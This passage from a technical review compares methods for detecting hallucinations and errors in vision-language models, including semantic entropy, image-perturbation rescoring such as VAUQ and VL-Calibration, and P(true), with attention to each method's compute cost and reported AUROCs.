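A server with enough capacity can generate all 21 HEDGE answers at once, so the user waits for the longest answer and then for the clustering. Generating the answers together is also efficient because the processor must read the model's weights from memory at each generation step, and one read can serve many answers. VL-Uncertainty has an extra stage because the small language model must write the paraphrases before the VLM can answer them.

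If the operator only wants to warn users about doubtful answers, the system can show each answer immediately and add any warning later. If the system withholds doubtful answers, every user has to wait for the check, including those whose answers are fine.

Generating the answers in parallel reduces the wait but not the total computation, and on a busy server the extra answers delay other users' requests. Altered images also need more memory, because the model must store separate keys and values for each one, while samples from the same image can share a single copy.

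Running answers in parallel can also interfere with reusing the prefill. Ten identical requests sent at the same moment may all begin before the first has stored its results. If they go to different machines, each machine has to process the image itself. To avoid this, NVIDIA's *Multimodal KV Routing* sends requests with the same image to the machine that already holds the results. Altered copies have little to reuse, so a service can spread them across idle machines without adding computation.

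### Comparing the answers

An entailment classifier reads two answers together, so each pair needs its own forward pass, or two if the detector tests both directions. The number of passes therefore grows with the square of the number of answers. An embedding model reads each answer once and turns it into a list of numbers. The detector then compares the lists by multiplying and adding, which takes far less computation than running a network. For HEDGE's 21 answers, embedding takes 21 forward passes, while testing entailment in both directions takes 420. With *n* = 30 there are 61 answers, and the counts rise to 61 and 3,660.

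The amount of computation these checks add depends on the length of the answers. Suppose the entailment classifier has a tenth as many parameters as the VLM. For one-word answers with the question attached, each check might process 30 tokens, so 420 checks would take about as much computation as 1,260 VLM tokens, adding 11% to the total in the earlier table. A pair of captions has about 540 tokens, so 420 checks would equal about 22,700 VLM tokens, and comparing the captions would take more computation than generating them.

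These figures are upper limits. HEDGE removes duplicates before it compares answers, so 21 one-word answers with only three different wordings need just six checks. Captions rarely repeat word for word, so removing duplicates helps least when the checks take the most compute. Farquhar and colleagues reduce the number of checks by comparing each new answer only with the first member of each cluster. If all 21 answers agree, this takes 40 checks.

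Embeddings add work of their own when the similarity threshold has to be tuned. Gautam and colleagues tried 20 values for each setting, using answers already labelled as right or wrong.

### How many answers are enough

Gautam and colleagues varied *n* from 1 to 30 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the radiology questions of VQA-RAD. The table averages their AUROCs over the four prompts and two clustering methods. Semantic entropy and RadFlag need *n* + 1 generations. VASE needs 2*n* + 1 because it also uses answers to the distorted images.

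| *n* | Semantic entropy | RadFlag | VASE | Generations for the first two | Generations for VASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 11 | 21 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 21 | 41 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 31 | 61 |

With *n* = 1, semantic entropy is no better than guessing, because one sample forms one cluster and the entropy is always 0. RadFlag can still compare that sample with the answer being checked. Its AUROC ranges from 0.55 to 0.68 depending on the setting, while VASE's ranges from 0.59 to 0.75. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend VASE for very small sampling budgets, but at *n* = 1 VASE uses one more generation than RadFlag. With three generations each, both average 0.67.

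Gautam and colleagues find that AUROC typically rises by no more than 0.01 to 0.02 beyond 10 to 15 samples. Some gains are larger with entailment clustering. For one-label answers, increasing *n* from 10 to 30 raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.76 to 0.79 and that of RadFlag from 0.75 to 0.79, while VASE stayed at 0.75. With 451 questions, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.05, so none of these differences is certain.

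The table also allows a fairer comparison between VASE and semantic entropy, with 21 generations each. VASE averages 0.73 and semantic entropy 0.74, and semantic entropy is ahead in six of the eight settings. The comparison is approximate because HEDGE clusters the clean and noisy answers together, so the noisy answers may have affected the clusters that semantic entropy uses. But on this model and dataset, an operator who can run 21 generations has no clear reason to use half of them on distorted images, which also require more prefill.

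### Stopping early

A detector can save computation by generating answers one at a time and stopping when more would not change its decision. With its threshold of 1, VL-Uncertainty cannot flag an answer once three of the five samples agree. If the first three agree, the system can stop after four generations instead of six and reach the same decision. If the model answers only "yes" or "no", no sampling is needed. This shortcut works only with a fixed threshold, because ranking answers by their scores requires all five samples.

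Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, developed a more general method for text models. Instead of calculating entropy directly from the samples, it maintains a range of plausible values and samples until the range is narrow enough. It works as follows:

1. The model generates an answer, and the detector assigns it to a semantic cluster.
2. The detector updates its estimate of how likely each meaning is. It also allows for meanings it has not yet seen, based on how many different meanings similar questions produced.
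3. It uses the probabilities of the answers themselves to rule out some possibilities. A meaning must be at least as likely as all the different wordings of it that have appeared so far put together.
4. It calculates the expected entropy and its variance. If the variance is still too high, it asks for another answer.

The third step can make even one sample informative. If a model gives the exact answer "an umbrella" a probability of 0.9, all other meanings together have a probability of at most 0.1. If there is only one other meaning, the entropy cannot exceed 0.33.

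Ciosek and colleagues tested this method on three text models and four question sets. On average, the method needed 59% as many samples as ordinary semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC. Its advantage was greatest with few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, it reached an AUROC of 0.74 with two samples per question, compared with 0.67 for discrete semantic entropy. With five samples, the figures were 0.76 and 0.73.

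If the same proportion held for VLMs, ten samples would become about six, and the maximum number of entailment checks would fall from 90 to 30. For one-word answers about the same image, this would save less than 1% of the VLM's work, because the samples already share their prefill. It would save much more with altered images, where each skipped answer also saves an encoding and a prefill. However, Ciosek and colleagues did not test perturbed inputs, and their method assumes that all samples come from the same distribution, whereas answers about altered copies of an image come from different ones.

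Stopping early also makes users wait longer, because the detector has to check each answer before stopping or requesting another. Generating a few answers at a time would be a compromise.

Another option is to sample only when a score that needs less compute suggests that the answer is doubtful. If 30% of questions went on to HEDGE with *n* = 10, the average would be seven generations per question instead of 21. However, this could miss wrong answers that the first score rates as confident. There seem to be no published measurements for VLMs of how much compute this would save or how many errors it would miss.

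### When the model is closed

Users of a closed model can't read its internal states or attention weights, or, increasingly, its output probabilities. Many current closed models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* notes that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

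Posts on OpenAI's developer forum give some idea of the restrictions, although they are users' reports and the rules change from model to model:

- Probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for models in the GPT-5 series, but finds that GPT-5.1 still returns some token probabilities. A reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that reasoning models have not offered them since o1-preview.
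- Temperature. A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* reports that GPT-5 nano accepts only a temperature of 1. The chat version of GPT-5 accepts other values but does not return probabilities.

When the temperature is fixed at 1, the user can still sample the extra answers, since most of these detectors draw them at that setting. But the user can't produce the low-temperature answer that the detectors normally check, so they have to check a random sample instead.

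Discrete semantic entropy still works under these restrictions because it needs only the text of the answers. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, uses the same approach when probabilities are missing, giving every sample equal weight. Ciosek and colleagues' method loses much of its advantage without answer probabilities, which they describe as key to their results.

Reasoning also removes most of the saving from shared prefill. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a one-word answer about the image in the earlier example. Ten more answers would then increase the work almost sixfold, whereas they would add 2% if the model answered directly.

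Users of a closed model can alter the image and ask again, but without token probabilities they can't measure how the change affects the probability of the model's original answer. Instead of sampling repeatedly, they can ask the model how confident it is or have another model grade the answer. Each takes about one extra generation.

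## Rescoring one answer under an altered image

An operator who can read a VLM's probabilities can test its answer against an altered image without generating a new answer. Suppose the VLM has answered "a red umbrella". The detector hides the umbrella, gives the model the altered image with the same question and answer, and measures the probability of each word in the answer. This takes one forward pass and needs no clustering, because the detector compares the probabilities of the same words under the two images.

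*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) uses a similar comparison to prevent hallucinations. It contrasts the model's outputs for the original image and a noisy copy while the model is writing its answer, because noise makes a VLM rely more on its language priors. Rescoring detectors make the comparison after the answer is finished and leave the answer unchanged.

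### A three-token example

The simplest score for a three-token answer is the average fall in the log-probability of its tokens:

shift = ⅓ Σ ln [*p*(*y*ₜ | original image) / *p*(*y*ₜ | altered image)]

Both probabilities also depend on the question and on the earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose the model gives "a", "red" and "umbrella" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 with the original image. If hiding the umbrella changes these to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the three logarithms are 0, 0.47 and 0.59, and the shift is 0.35. If they change only to 0.9, 0.75 and 0.9, the shift is 0.02.

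A large shift means the hidden part of the image supported the answer. A small shift means the model would have been almost as likely to write the answer without that part, because the text or the rest of the image suggests it. As with changed answers, neither result proves that the answer is right or wrong.

A detector can also compare the whole distribution at each position, either by measuring how much the entropy rises or by computing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p*(*w*) ln [*p*(*w*)/*p*′(*w*)]. Here *p* and *p*′ are the distributions for the original and altered images, and the sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The table gives all three scores, averaged over the tokens, assuming the model considers only one alternative at each position.

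| Image | "a" | "red" | "umbrella" | Fall in log-probability | Rise in entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | | | |
| Umbrella hidden, model becomes unsure | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Umbrella hidden, model barely changes | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Umbrella hidden, model prefers other words | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.19 | 0 | 0.86 |

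In the last row, the model has switched to other words and is as confident in them as it was in the original ones. The KL divergence is large, but the entropy is unchanged because the probabilities are just as concentrated. A detector that uses KL divergence and one that uses entropy can therefore reach opposite conclusions when rescoring the same answer.

### How VAUQ scores an answer

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, use the rise in entropy. Their method, Vision-Aware Uncertainty Quantification, assumes that an image the model is using properly should make it less uncertain. It works as follows:

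1. The VLM answers the question by always choosing the most probable token. The detector calculates *H*, the average entropy of the distributions from which it chose.
2. For each image token, the detector adds up the attention weights from the answer's tokens, across all the attention heads in a range of middle and later layers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are layers 10 to 25.
3. It hides the K% of image tokens with the highest totals. The published settings for K range from 20 to 80.
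4. It rescores the answer without those tokens and calculates the new average entropy, *H*ₘ.
5. The score is *H* − α(*H*ₘ − *H*), where α is a weight. A higher score means that the answer is more likely to be wrong.

The Image-Information Score is the difference *H*ₘ − *H*. In the three-token example, *H* is 0.38. With α = 0.6, one of the published settings, the VAUQ score is 0.27 if hiding the umbrella makes the model's predictions uncertain, 0.37 if it barely changes them and 0.38 if it shifts probability to other words. VAUQ therefore rates the last case as the most likely hallucination, although the answer there depends most on the umbrella.

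The detector stops the decoder from attending to the selected image tokens instead of editing the image, so it doesn't have to encode a second image. However, image encoders usually let patches exchange information, so the remaining tokens may still contain information from the hidden patches.

### How well VAUQ performs

Park, Oh and colleagues compared VAUQ with eight other detectors on four VLMs: two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. They used VILP, MM-Vet, VisualCoT, in which annotators marked the image region needed for each answer, and CVBench, a multiple-choice test of skills such as counting and judging depth. GPT-5 judged the free-form answers against references, so the labels again mark incorrect answers, whatever the cause. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four VLMs for VAUQ and three of the other detectors. Perplexity is based on the probabilities of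 the answer's tokens.

| Benchmark | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty | VAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILP | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| MM-Vet | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| VisualCoT | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| CVBench | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

VAUQ had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and VL-Uncertainty had the highest in the other two. Part of VAUQ's lead over semantic entropy comes from Qwen2.5-VL, where semantic entropy was close to chance on three of the four benchmarks. On MM-Vet, semantic entropy scored 0.60 for this model, whereas Ta and colleagues measured 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL on the same questions. Without Qwen2.5-VL, VAUQ's average lead over semantic entropy falls from 0.07 to 0.04. On HallusionBench, a separate test for language priors and visual illusions, VAUQ led the best sampling method by 0.02 for LLaVA-1.5-7B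 and by only 0.003 for Qwen2.5-VL.

The main comparison doesn't include the entropy of the original answer as a baseline, though it is the first term of VAUQ's formula and needs no second pass, so it is hard to know how much the rescoring adds on most of the benchmarks. VAUQ's α and K were also tuned on held-out questions for each model and benchmark.

The VisualCoT annotations can be used to test whether VAUQ hides the right part of the image. Averaged over three VLMs, the AUROC was 0.752 when the detector hid the annotated region, 0.743 when it used attention to choose what to hide, 0.727 with a blank image and 0.708 with a random mask. Attention is nearly as good a guide as the annotations, but the blank image scores only 0.016 lower than attention. This gap may be small partly because the tuned settings for VisualCoT hide 50% to 60% of the image tokens, much more than a single object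 usually occupies. Park, Oh and colleagues also show a failure in an image with several prominent objects, where attention misses some of the relevant ones.

On VILP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, VAUQ took 0.73 seconds per question, compared with 7.05 for semantic entropy and 13.6 for VL-Uncertainty. A detector that only read the attention weights from the original generation took 0.39 seconds, which suggests that VAUQ's extra work added about a third of a second. VAUQ's speed advantage over semantic entropy and VL-Uncertainty may be smaller on a server that reuses the prefill for extra samples, because VAUQ has to repeat almost the whole prefill to rescore the answer with image tokens hidden.

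### The visual-certainty estimate in VL-Calibration

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, use the KL divergence, and they use it mainly for training. They want a VLM to state two levels of confidence, one in what it sees and one in its reasoning. They can check the final answer against a reference, but they have no labels for whether the model read the image correctly. They therefore estimate this from the model's own probabilities:

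1. The VLM describes the image before it starts to reason.
2. The detector masks a random 80% of the image patches and rescores the description.
3. It calculates *D*, the average KL divergence between the original and new distributions, and *H*, the average entropy with the original image.
4. The visual certainty is ln *D* − ln *H*, with a small constant added to *D* and *H* so that neither logarithm is undefined.

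The estimate is high when the description depends on the image and the model is sure of its words. In the three-token example, the estimate is −0.7 if hiding the evidence makes the model unsure, −5.1 if it barely changes the model's predictions, and 0.8 if it makes the model prefer other words. The last case scores as the most certain here but the most suspicious under VAUQ. KL divergence seems better for such cases, because a model that gives up its answer when the evidence is hidden was clearly using that evidence.

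Xiao and colleagues tested the estimate as a detector on 1,500 detailed captions by Qwen3-VL-4B, with Gemini 3 Pro judging whether each caption was correct. Its AUROC was 0.746, higher than that of VL-Uncertainty and other baselines. The best baseline scored captions only by how concentrated the token probabilities were, and the estimate beat it only when the mask covered more than about 65% of the image. The test used one small model and one AI judge. It also scored whole captions, so it does not show whether the estimate can locate the false detail in a caption.

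They then trained Qwen3-VL-4B with different perturbations. The next table gives averages over 13 benchmarks, most of which test visual reasoning. The AUROCs measure how well the trained model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so they reflect the whole training procedure, not just the estimate.

| Perturbation used in training | AUROC of stated confidence | Model's accuracy |
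|---|---|---|
| Random mask, 20% | 0.688 | 65.0% |
| Random mask, 50% | 0.711 | 68.2% |
| Random mask, 80% | 0.763 | 72.7% |
| Random mask, 100% | 0.722 | 69.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.758 | 70.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.749 | 71.4% |
| Crop to the central 50% | 0.706 | 69.9% |

Strong blur and noise worked about as well as the 80% mask. Blur and the mask differed by 0.005, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.009 across five runs of the model trained with the mask. Weak masks and the crop did worse, probably because too much of the evidence remained visible.

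Random masking did better than a blank image here but worse in VAUQ, possibly because the detectors rescore different kinds of text. A detailed description draws on most of the image, so a random mask will hide something relevant, but the answer to a narrow question may depend on a small region that the mask leaves visible.

*Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026) presents another divergence score and tests how it responds to different perturbations. Blurring the image changes the score little and mixing in a different background raises it sharply, while both raise semantic entropy slightly. This is evidence that the score can distinguish harmless from misleading changes to an image, which is a different task from distinguishing right from wrong answers.

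The second forward pass added 12 seconds to a 100-second training step for the 4-billion-parameter model and 15 seconds to a 140-second step for an 8-billion-parameter one. Xiao and colleagues describe this as an overhead of 11%. In deployment, the trained model outputs its confidence without a masked image, so it doesn't need the second pass. An operator who uses the estimate itself as a detector needs an extra pass for every answer. That pass will usually take up a larger share of the total time than it does in training, where each step also includes generating eight answers to each question and updating the model.

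### Using the shift to weight tokens

In a long answer, words such as "a" and "is" barely depend on the image, so an average over all tokens can hide a change in the few that matter. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) rescores the answer with the image removed and measures how much the prediction at each token changes, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. The score is the average entropy of the tokens, with more weight on those whose predictions changed most. A second version weights tokens by the attention they give to the image, and a third combines the two.

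The table shows their AUROCs, averaged over seven VLMs and four question sets: OK-VQA, AdVQA, VQA-RAD and VizWiz (which contains photographs taken by blind people). The times were measured on OK-VQA and include generating the answer.

| Score | Average AUROC | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, unweighted | 0.633 | 1.01 |
| Weighted by the shift | 0.634 | 1.32 |
| Weighted by attention | 0.656 | 1.21 |
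| Weighted by both | 0.662 | 1.37 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.649 | 4.69 |
| Kernel language entropy, another sampling method | 0.669 | 5.68 |

The shift alone barely improves on plain entropy, and adding it to attention raises the AUROC by only 0.006, so the second forward pass is hardly worth running for this purpose. The weights must also sum to the same total for every answer, so they have no effect on single-token answers.

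### Perturbing the image encoder

Some misreadings begin in the image encoder. In *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations*, Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025) therefore look for uncertainty there, before the model generates any text.

Seo and colleagues first measured the uncertainty of image tokens with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with different random parts switched off. They treated a token as uncertain if its values varied a lot between runs. When they grouped tokens by this variance, the groups with higher variance had higher CHAIR rates, meaning more hallucinated objects in the captions. They call the relationship "strong" because the *p*-values of the rank correlations were below 0.05, but a low *p*-value indicates only that a trend is unlikely to be due to chance. Grouping also averages out much of the variation between images, so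 a clear trend across groups may not help much in predicting whether a particular caption contains a hallucination.

Dropout took 1,000 passes through the encoder, so they developed a cheaper substitute:

1. The encoder processes the original image.
2. An optimisation procedure adds a small amount of noise to the image and adjusts it to change the encoder's output as much as possible. This takes 100 iterations.
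3. For each image token, the detector measures how far its representation has moved in the encoder's early layers.
4. It combines these distances into a map and marks the tokens that moved furthest as uncertain.

They prove that, when the movement is small, this procedure gives an upper bound on each token's uncertainty. They use early layers because the movement is smallest there. The resulting maps closely resemble those from dropout and take about a fifth of the time. Although the method needs no sampling, it still takes roughly as long as 200 passes through the encoder. But the encoder is much smaller than the decoder, and the same map can be used for every question about an image.

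Seo and colleagues use the map to reduce hallucination by masking the uncertain tokens in the encoder's middle layers, which lowers the CHAIR rates. This result supports the link between uncertain tokens and hallucinated objects, but it does not measure how well the map would detect hallucinations. The map alone cannot show whether an answer is hallucinated, because it is the same whether the model writes "an umbrella" or "a cane". A detector would have to connect each word to the image tokens it describes.

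### When the model uses the image and misreads it

Suppose the VLM misreads the closed umbrella as a cane. It answers "cane" with a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.5 when the detector hides the umbrella. If there is only one alternative word, VAUQ's score is −0.10 and VL-Calibration's visual certainty is 0.9. Both detectors would rate this wrong answer as more reliable than "a red umbrella" in any of the three cases in the earlier example. Both formulas give better scores to answers that are confident and depend on the image, even when the VLM has misread the image.

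Park, Oh and colleagues give an example where the model attends to the right region and still answers incorrectly. Xiao and colleagues trained a model to report its visual confidence accurately, then manually reviewed 1,000 answers. They found that invented or misread visual details were still the main cause of high-confidence wrong answers.

How much an answer depends on the image is still informative on average. Hoche and colleagues compared the internal states of several VLMs with and without the image on OK-VQA, and found a larger difference for correct, confident answers than for incorrect, uncertain ones. The encoder map might also catch some misreadings that rescoring misses, such as the umbrella if its tokens are unstable, but not if the encoder consistently represents it as a cane.

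### When the text alone makes the right answer likely

Hiding the image may barely change the probability of a correct answer that the text already makes likely, such as "blue" for the sky in an ordinary photograph. A rescoring detector can therefore misclassify that answer as a hallucination.

VILP shows how often this matters, because it pairs each question with a factual image, which agrees with what the text suggests, and a counterfactual one, which does not. Park, Oh and colleagues report AUROCs for the two halves separately:

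| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B, factual | LLaVA-1.5-7B, counterfactual | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, factual | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.832 | 0.484 | 0.684 | 0.445 |
| Image-Information Score alone | 0.609 | 0.752 | 0.565 | 0.630 |
| VAUQ, which combines them | 0.836 | 0.704 | 0.681 | 0.601 |

On the factual images, the Image-Information Score is a weak detector and adds almost nothing to entropy. On the counterfactual images, it does much better than entropy, which is slightly worse than guessing because the model is often confident in the answer that the text suggests. Combining the two avoids the worst result on each set of images, but scores about 0.03 to 0.05 lower on the counterfactual images than the Image-Information Score alone.

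VAUQ's AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL was 0.64 on the paired images combined. Ta and colleagues' Visual Semantic Entropy scored 0.65 for Qwen2.5-VL on VILP, using ten extra answers. The two studies may have used different VILP questions and labelled the answers differently, but the similar scores suggest that one rescoring pass can detect these errors about as well as repeated sampling with noisy images.

The best value of α depends on how often the image contradicts what the text suggests, which an operator may not know in advance. For Qwen2.5-VL, the tuned values ranged from 0.1 on MM-Vet to 2.0 on CVBench. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, using MM-Vet's settings on CVBench lowered AUROC only from 0.732 to 0.723, but that model's tuned values for the two benchmarks were much closer together, at 0.6 and 1.2.

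## Output probabilities and self-evaluation compared with sampling

Some detectors use the probabilities the VLM computed while writing its answer, and others prompt the VLM to assess that answer. Neither kind needs repeated sampling or an altered image.

### The scores and the extra work they need

Suppose a VLM answers "a red umbrella" and gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, with one alternative at each position.

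- Token entropy measures how widely the probability is spread at each position: *H*ₜ = −Σ *p*(*w*) ln *p*(*w*), summed over every token *w* in the vocabulary. The three values here are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.33. A detector uses their mean (0.38) or their maximum (0.50).
- Negative log-likelihood is −ln *p*(*y*ₜ), which depends only on the token the model wrote. The values are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.11, with a mean of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.22.
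- Stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100% that the prompt asks the model to write next to its answer.
- Abstention is a yes-or-no signal. The prompt tells the model to reply "unknown" if it cannot answer confidently.
- P(true) comes from work on text models, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model reads the question and its own answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The detector calculates P(true) = *p*(A) / [*p*(A) + *p*(B)] and uses 1 − P(true) as the uncertainty. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, P(true) is 0.75 and the uncertainty is 0.25.

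| Score | Extra work | Needs output probabilities | Sampling-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy or negative log-likelihood of the answer | None | Yes | Yes |
| The same at a higher temperature | One generation | Yes | No |
| Stated confidence | A few more tokens | No | Yes |
| Abstention, in the original prompt | None | No | Yes |
| Abstention, as a separate check | One generation | No | No |
| P(true) | One forward pass | Yes | Yes |

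P(true) improved in text models when they saw several of their own samples before judging one answer, but that version is no longer sampling-free.

### Twelve models and five benchmarks

Seifi and colleagues compared these scores with sampling methods on twelve open VLMs from the InternVL and Qwen-VL series, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. ScienceQA (2,017 questions), MMMU (825) and MM-Vet (218) take short answers, FSVQA (200) requires full sentences, and LLaVA-Bench (60) takes long answers. They also ran MM-Vet again with an instruction to answer in detail. All the tests measured how well the methods detected errors in general, not hallucinations in the narrower sense. The table shows averages over the models and three random seeds.

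| Method | Cost | AUROC, short | AUROC, sentence | AUROC, long | AUROC, all | Coverage at 20% risk, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 1× | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Stated confidence | 1× | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Maximum token entropy | 1× | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
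| P(true) | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 6× | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| VASE | 6× | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11× | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 11× | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

On average, P(true) matches semantic entropy, VASE and VL-Uncertainty without generating another answer. Only kernel language entropy does better, by 0.03. The average gives every benchmark equal weight, so the 60 questions from LLaVA-Bench count as much as the 2,017 from ScienceQA.

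The cost column counts a whole generation and a single forward pass as the same amount of work. For a 200-word caption, it lists both a second generation and P(true) as 2×, although the generation takes hundreds of forward passes and P(true) takes only one over the finished caption. For short answers, the column can overstate the computation sampling needs, because a server that reuses the prefill can generate ten more one-word answers with about 2% more VLM computation. The column also omits the entailment checks, up to 90 per question, which here run on a 7-billion-parameter language model.

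The compute figure for VASE may be too low. With five answers from clean images and five from noisy ones, it would need 11 generations. At every answer length, its AUROCs are within 0.01 of those for semantic entropy with ten samples, as we would expect if VASE also used ten.

### How kernel language entropy works

Semantic entropy sorts answers into separate clusters, so two answers either mean the same thing or are completely different. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) uses degrees of similarity instead. Seifi and colleagues calculate it as follows:

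1. The VLM gives ten answers at a temperature of 1, and a language model tests whether each answer implies each of the others.
2. Every pair of answers gets a weight of 2 if they imply each other, 1 if only one implies the other, and 0 if neither does.
3. The detector builds the matrix *K* = exp(−0.3*L*), where *L* is the graph Laplacian. *L* has each answer's total weight on the diagonal and the negative of the pair weights elsewhere. This step spreads similarity through the network, so two answers can count as related because both resemble a third.
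4. It divides *K* by the sum of its diagonal entries and computes the von Neumann entropy, −Σ λ ln λ, where the λ are the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. They add up to 1, like probabilities.

Suppose five of the ten answers are "an umbrella". The table shows how the score depends on the other five.

| Other five answers | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "it's an umbrella" | 0 | 0.15 |
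| "a closed umbrella" | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| "a cane" | 0.69 | 1.37 |

Semantic entropy treats "a closed umbrella" and "a cane" as equally different from "an umbrella", because neither means exactly the same thing. Kernel language entropy counts "a closed umbrella" as a much smaller disagreement than "a cane". Like discrete semantic entropy, it needs only the text of the answers.

The difference matters most when the answers fall into many clusters. On MM-Vet's short answers, ten samples formed 5.6 clusters on average, and kernel language entropy had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. On ScienceQA, the samples formed only 1.4 clusters on average, and kernel language entropy had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy.

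### Perturbation against plain resampling

VL-Uncertainty and semantic entropy had the same average AUROC with ten samples each, so blurring the image and rewording the question did not help overall. VL-Uncertainty did better on LLaVA-Bench, with an AUROC of 0.75, and worse on the sentence-length answers of FSVQA. On MM-Vet, Zhang and colleagues had reported clear gains in accuracy using a threshold of 1 throughout. When Seifi and colleagues set a separate threshold for each method and model, VL-Uncertainty's decisions on MM-Vet were right 68.8% of the time and semantic entropy's 68.7%. A good deal of the earlier gains therefore probably came from the choice of threshold.

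A further test on a subset of the questions separated the two kinds of perturbation:

| What varies across the answers | AUROC | Coverage at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling only (semantic entropy) | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Sampling and blur | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Sampling and paraphrases | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.67 | 0.14 |

These results apply to blur with radii up to 1.4. Seifi and colleagues did not test noise or A-OKVQA, so their results do not contradict those of Ta and colleagues, who improved semantic entropy on that benchmark by adding noise.

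Drawing more samples without perturbation may be a better use of computation. For the Qwen models, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 20 raised AUROC only from 0.66 to 0.68, but raised coverage at 20% risk from 0.18 to 0.27. With more samples, the score can take more values, which breaks some ties among answers that look equally safe.

### Entropy at a higher temperature

The answers in this study were generated at a temperature of 0.1, where maximum token entropy has an AUROC of 0.60. Generating a second answer at a temperature of 1 raises the AUROC to 0.67. On ScienceQA, it rises from 0.59 to 0.79.

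Seifi and colleagues explain that a low temperature sharpens the probabilities until the entropy is close to zero. With raw scores of 3 for "umbrella" and 2 for "cane", the entropy is 0.58 at a temperature of 1 and 0.0005 at 0.1. But AUROC depends only on the order of the entropies. If two words compete at each position, lowering the temperature shrinks every entropy without changing that order, so sharpening alone cannot explain the loss.

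A more likely cause is that Seifi and colleagues calculate entropy after discarding unlikely tokens. Their sampling procedure keeps only the most probable tokens that together account for 90% of the probability. With two competing words at a temperature of 0.1, it keeps only the more probable word if that word's probability at a temperature of 1 is above about 55%. The entropy is then 0, so the detector gives the same score to a word with a probability of 56% as to one with 99%. At a temperature of 1, the second word is discarded only when the first has a probability above 90%. For P(true), they switched this filter off because it would have pushed many of the probabilities to 0.5 or 1.

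Entropy at a temperature of 1 isn't sampling-free in Seifi and colleagues' procedure, because it requires generating a second answer. They argue that an operator can't obtain it by rescaling the stored scores, because one different token changes every distribution after it. A one-token answer has no later content to change. The raw scores for the first token depend only on the image and the question, so dividing them by 1 instead of 0.1 gives the exact distribution that the second generation would use. Multiple-choice answers are usually a single option number and an end marker, so rescaling should come very close to the reported AUROCs of 0.79 on ScienceQA and 0.72 on MMMU with 1× compute, though Seifi and colleagues did not test this.

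Sampling one-token answers also adds little if the probabilities are available, because ten samples give only a rough estimate of a distribution that the model has already computed. Semantic entropy scored 0.79 on ScienceQA and 0.68 on MMMU, no better than the entropy of one answer.

For longer answers, an operator can still calculate the entropy at each position in the original answer, using a temperature of 1. This requires no sampling, but it misses any change in meaning that a second answer would reveal. Hoche and colleagues define token entropy without a temperature or a filter, and in their tests on seven VLMs it averaged 0.633, which was 0.016 below semantic entropy. The loss from not sampling may therefore be small, at least for the brief answers in their datasets.

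### Why answer length changes the ranking

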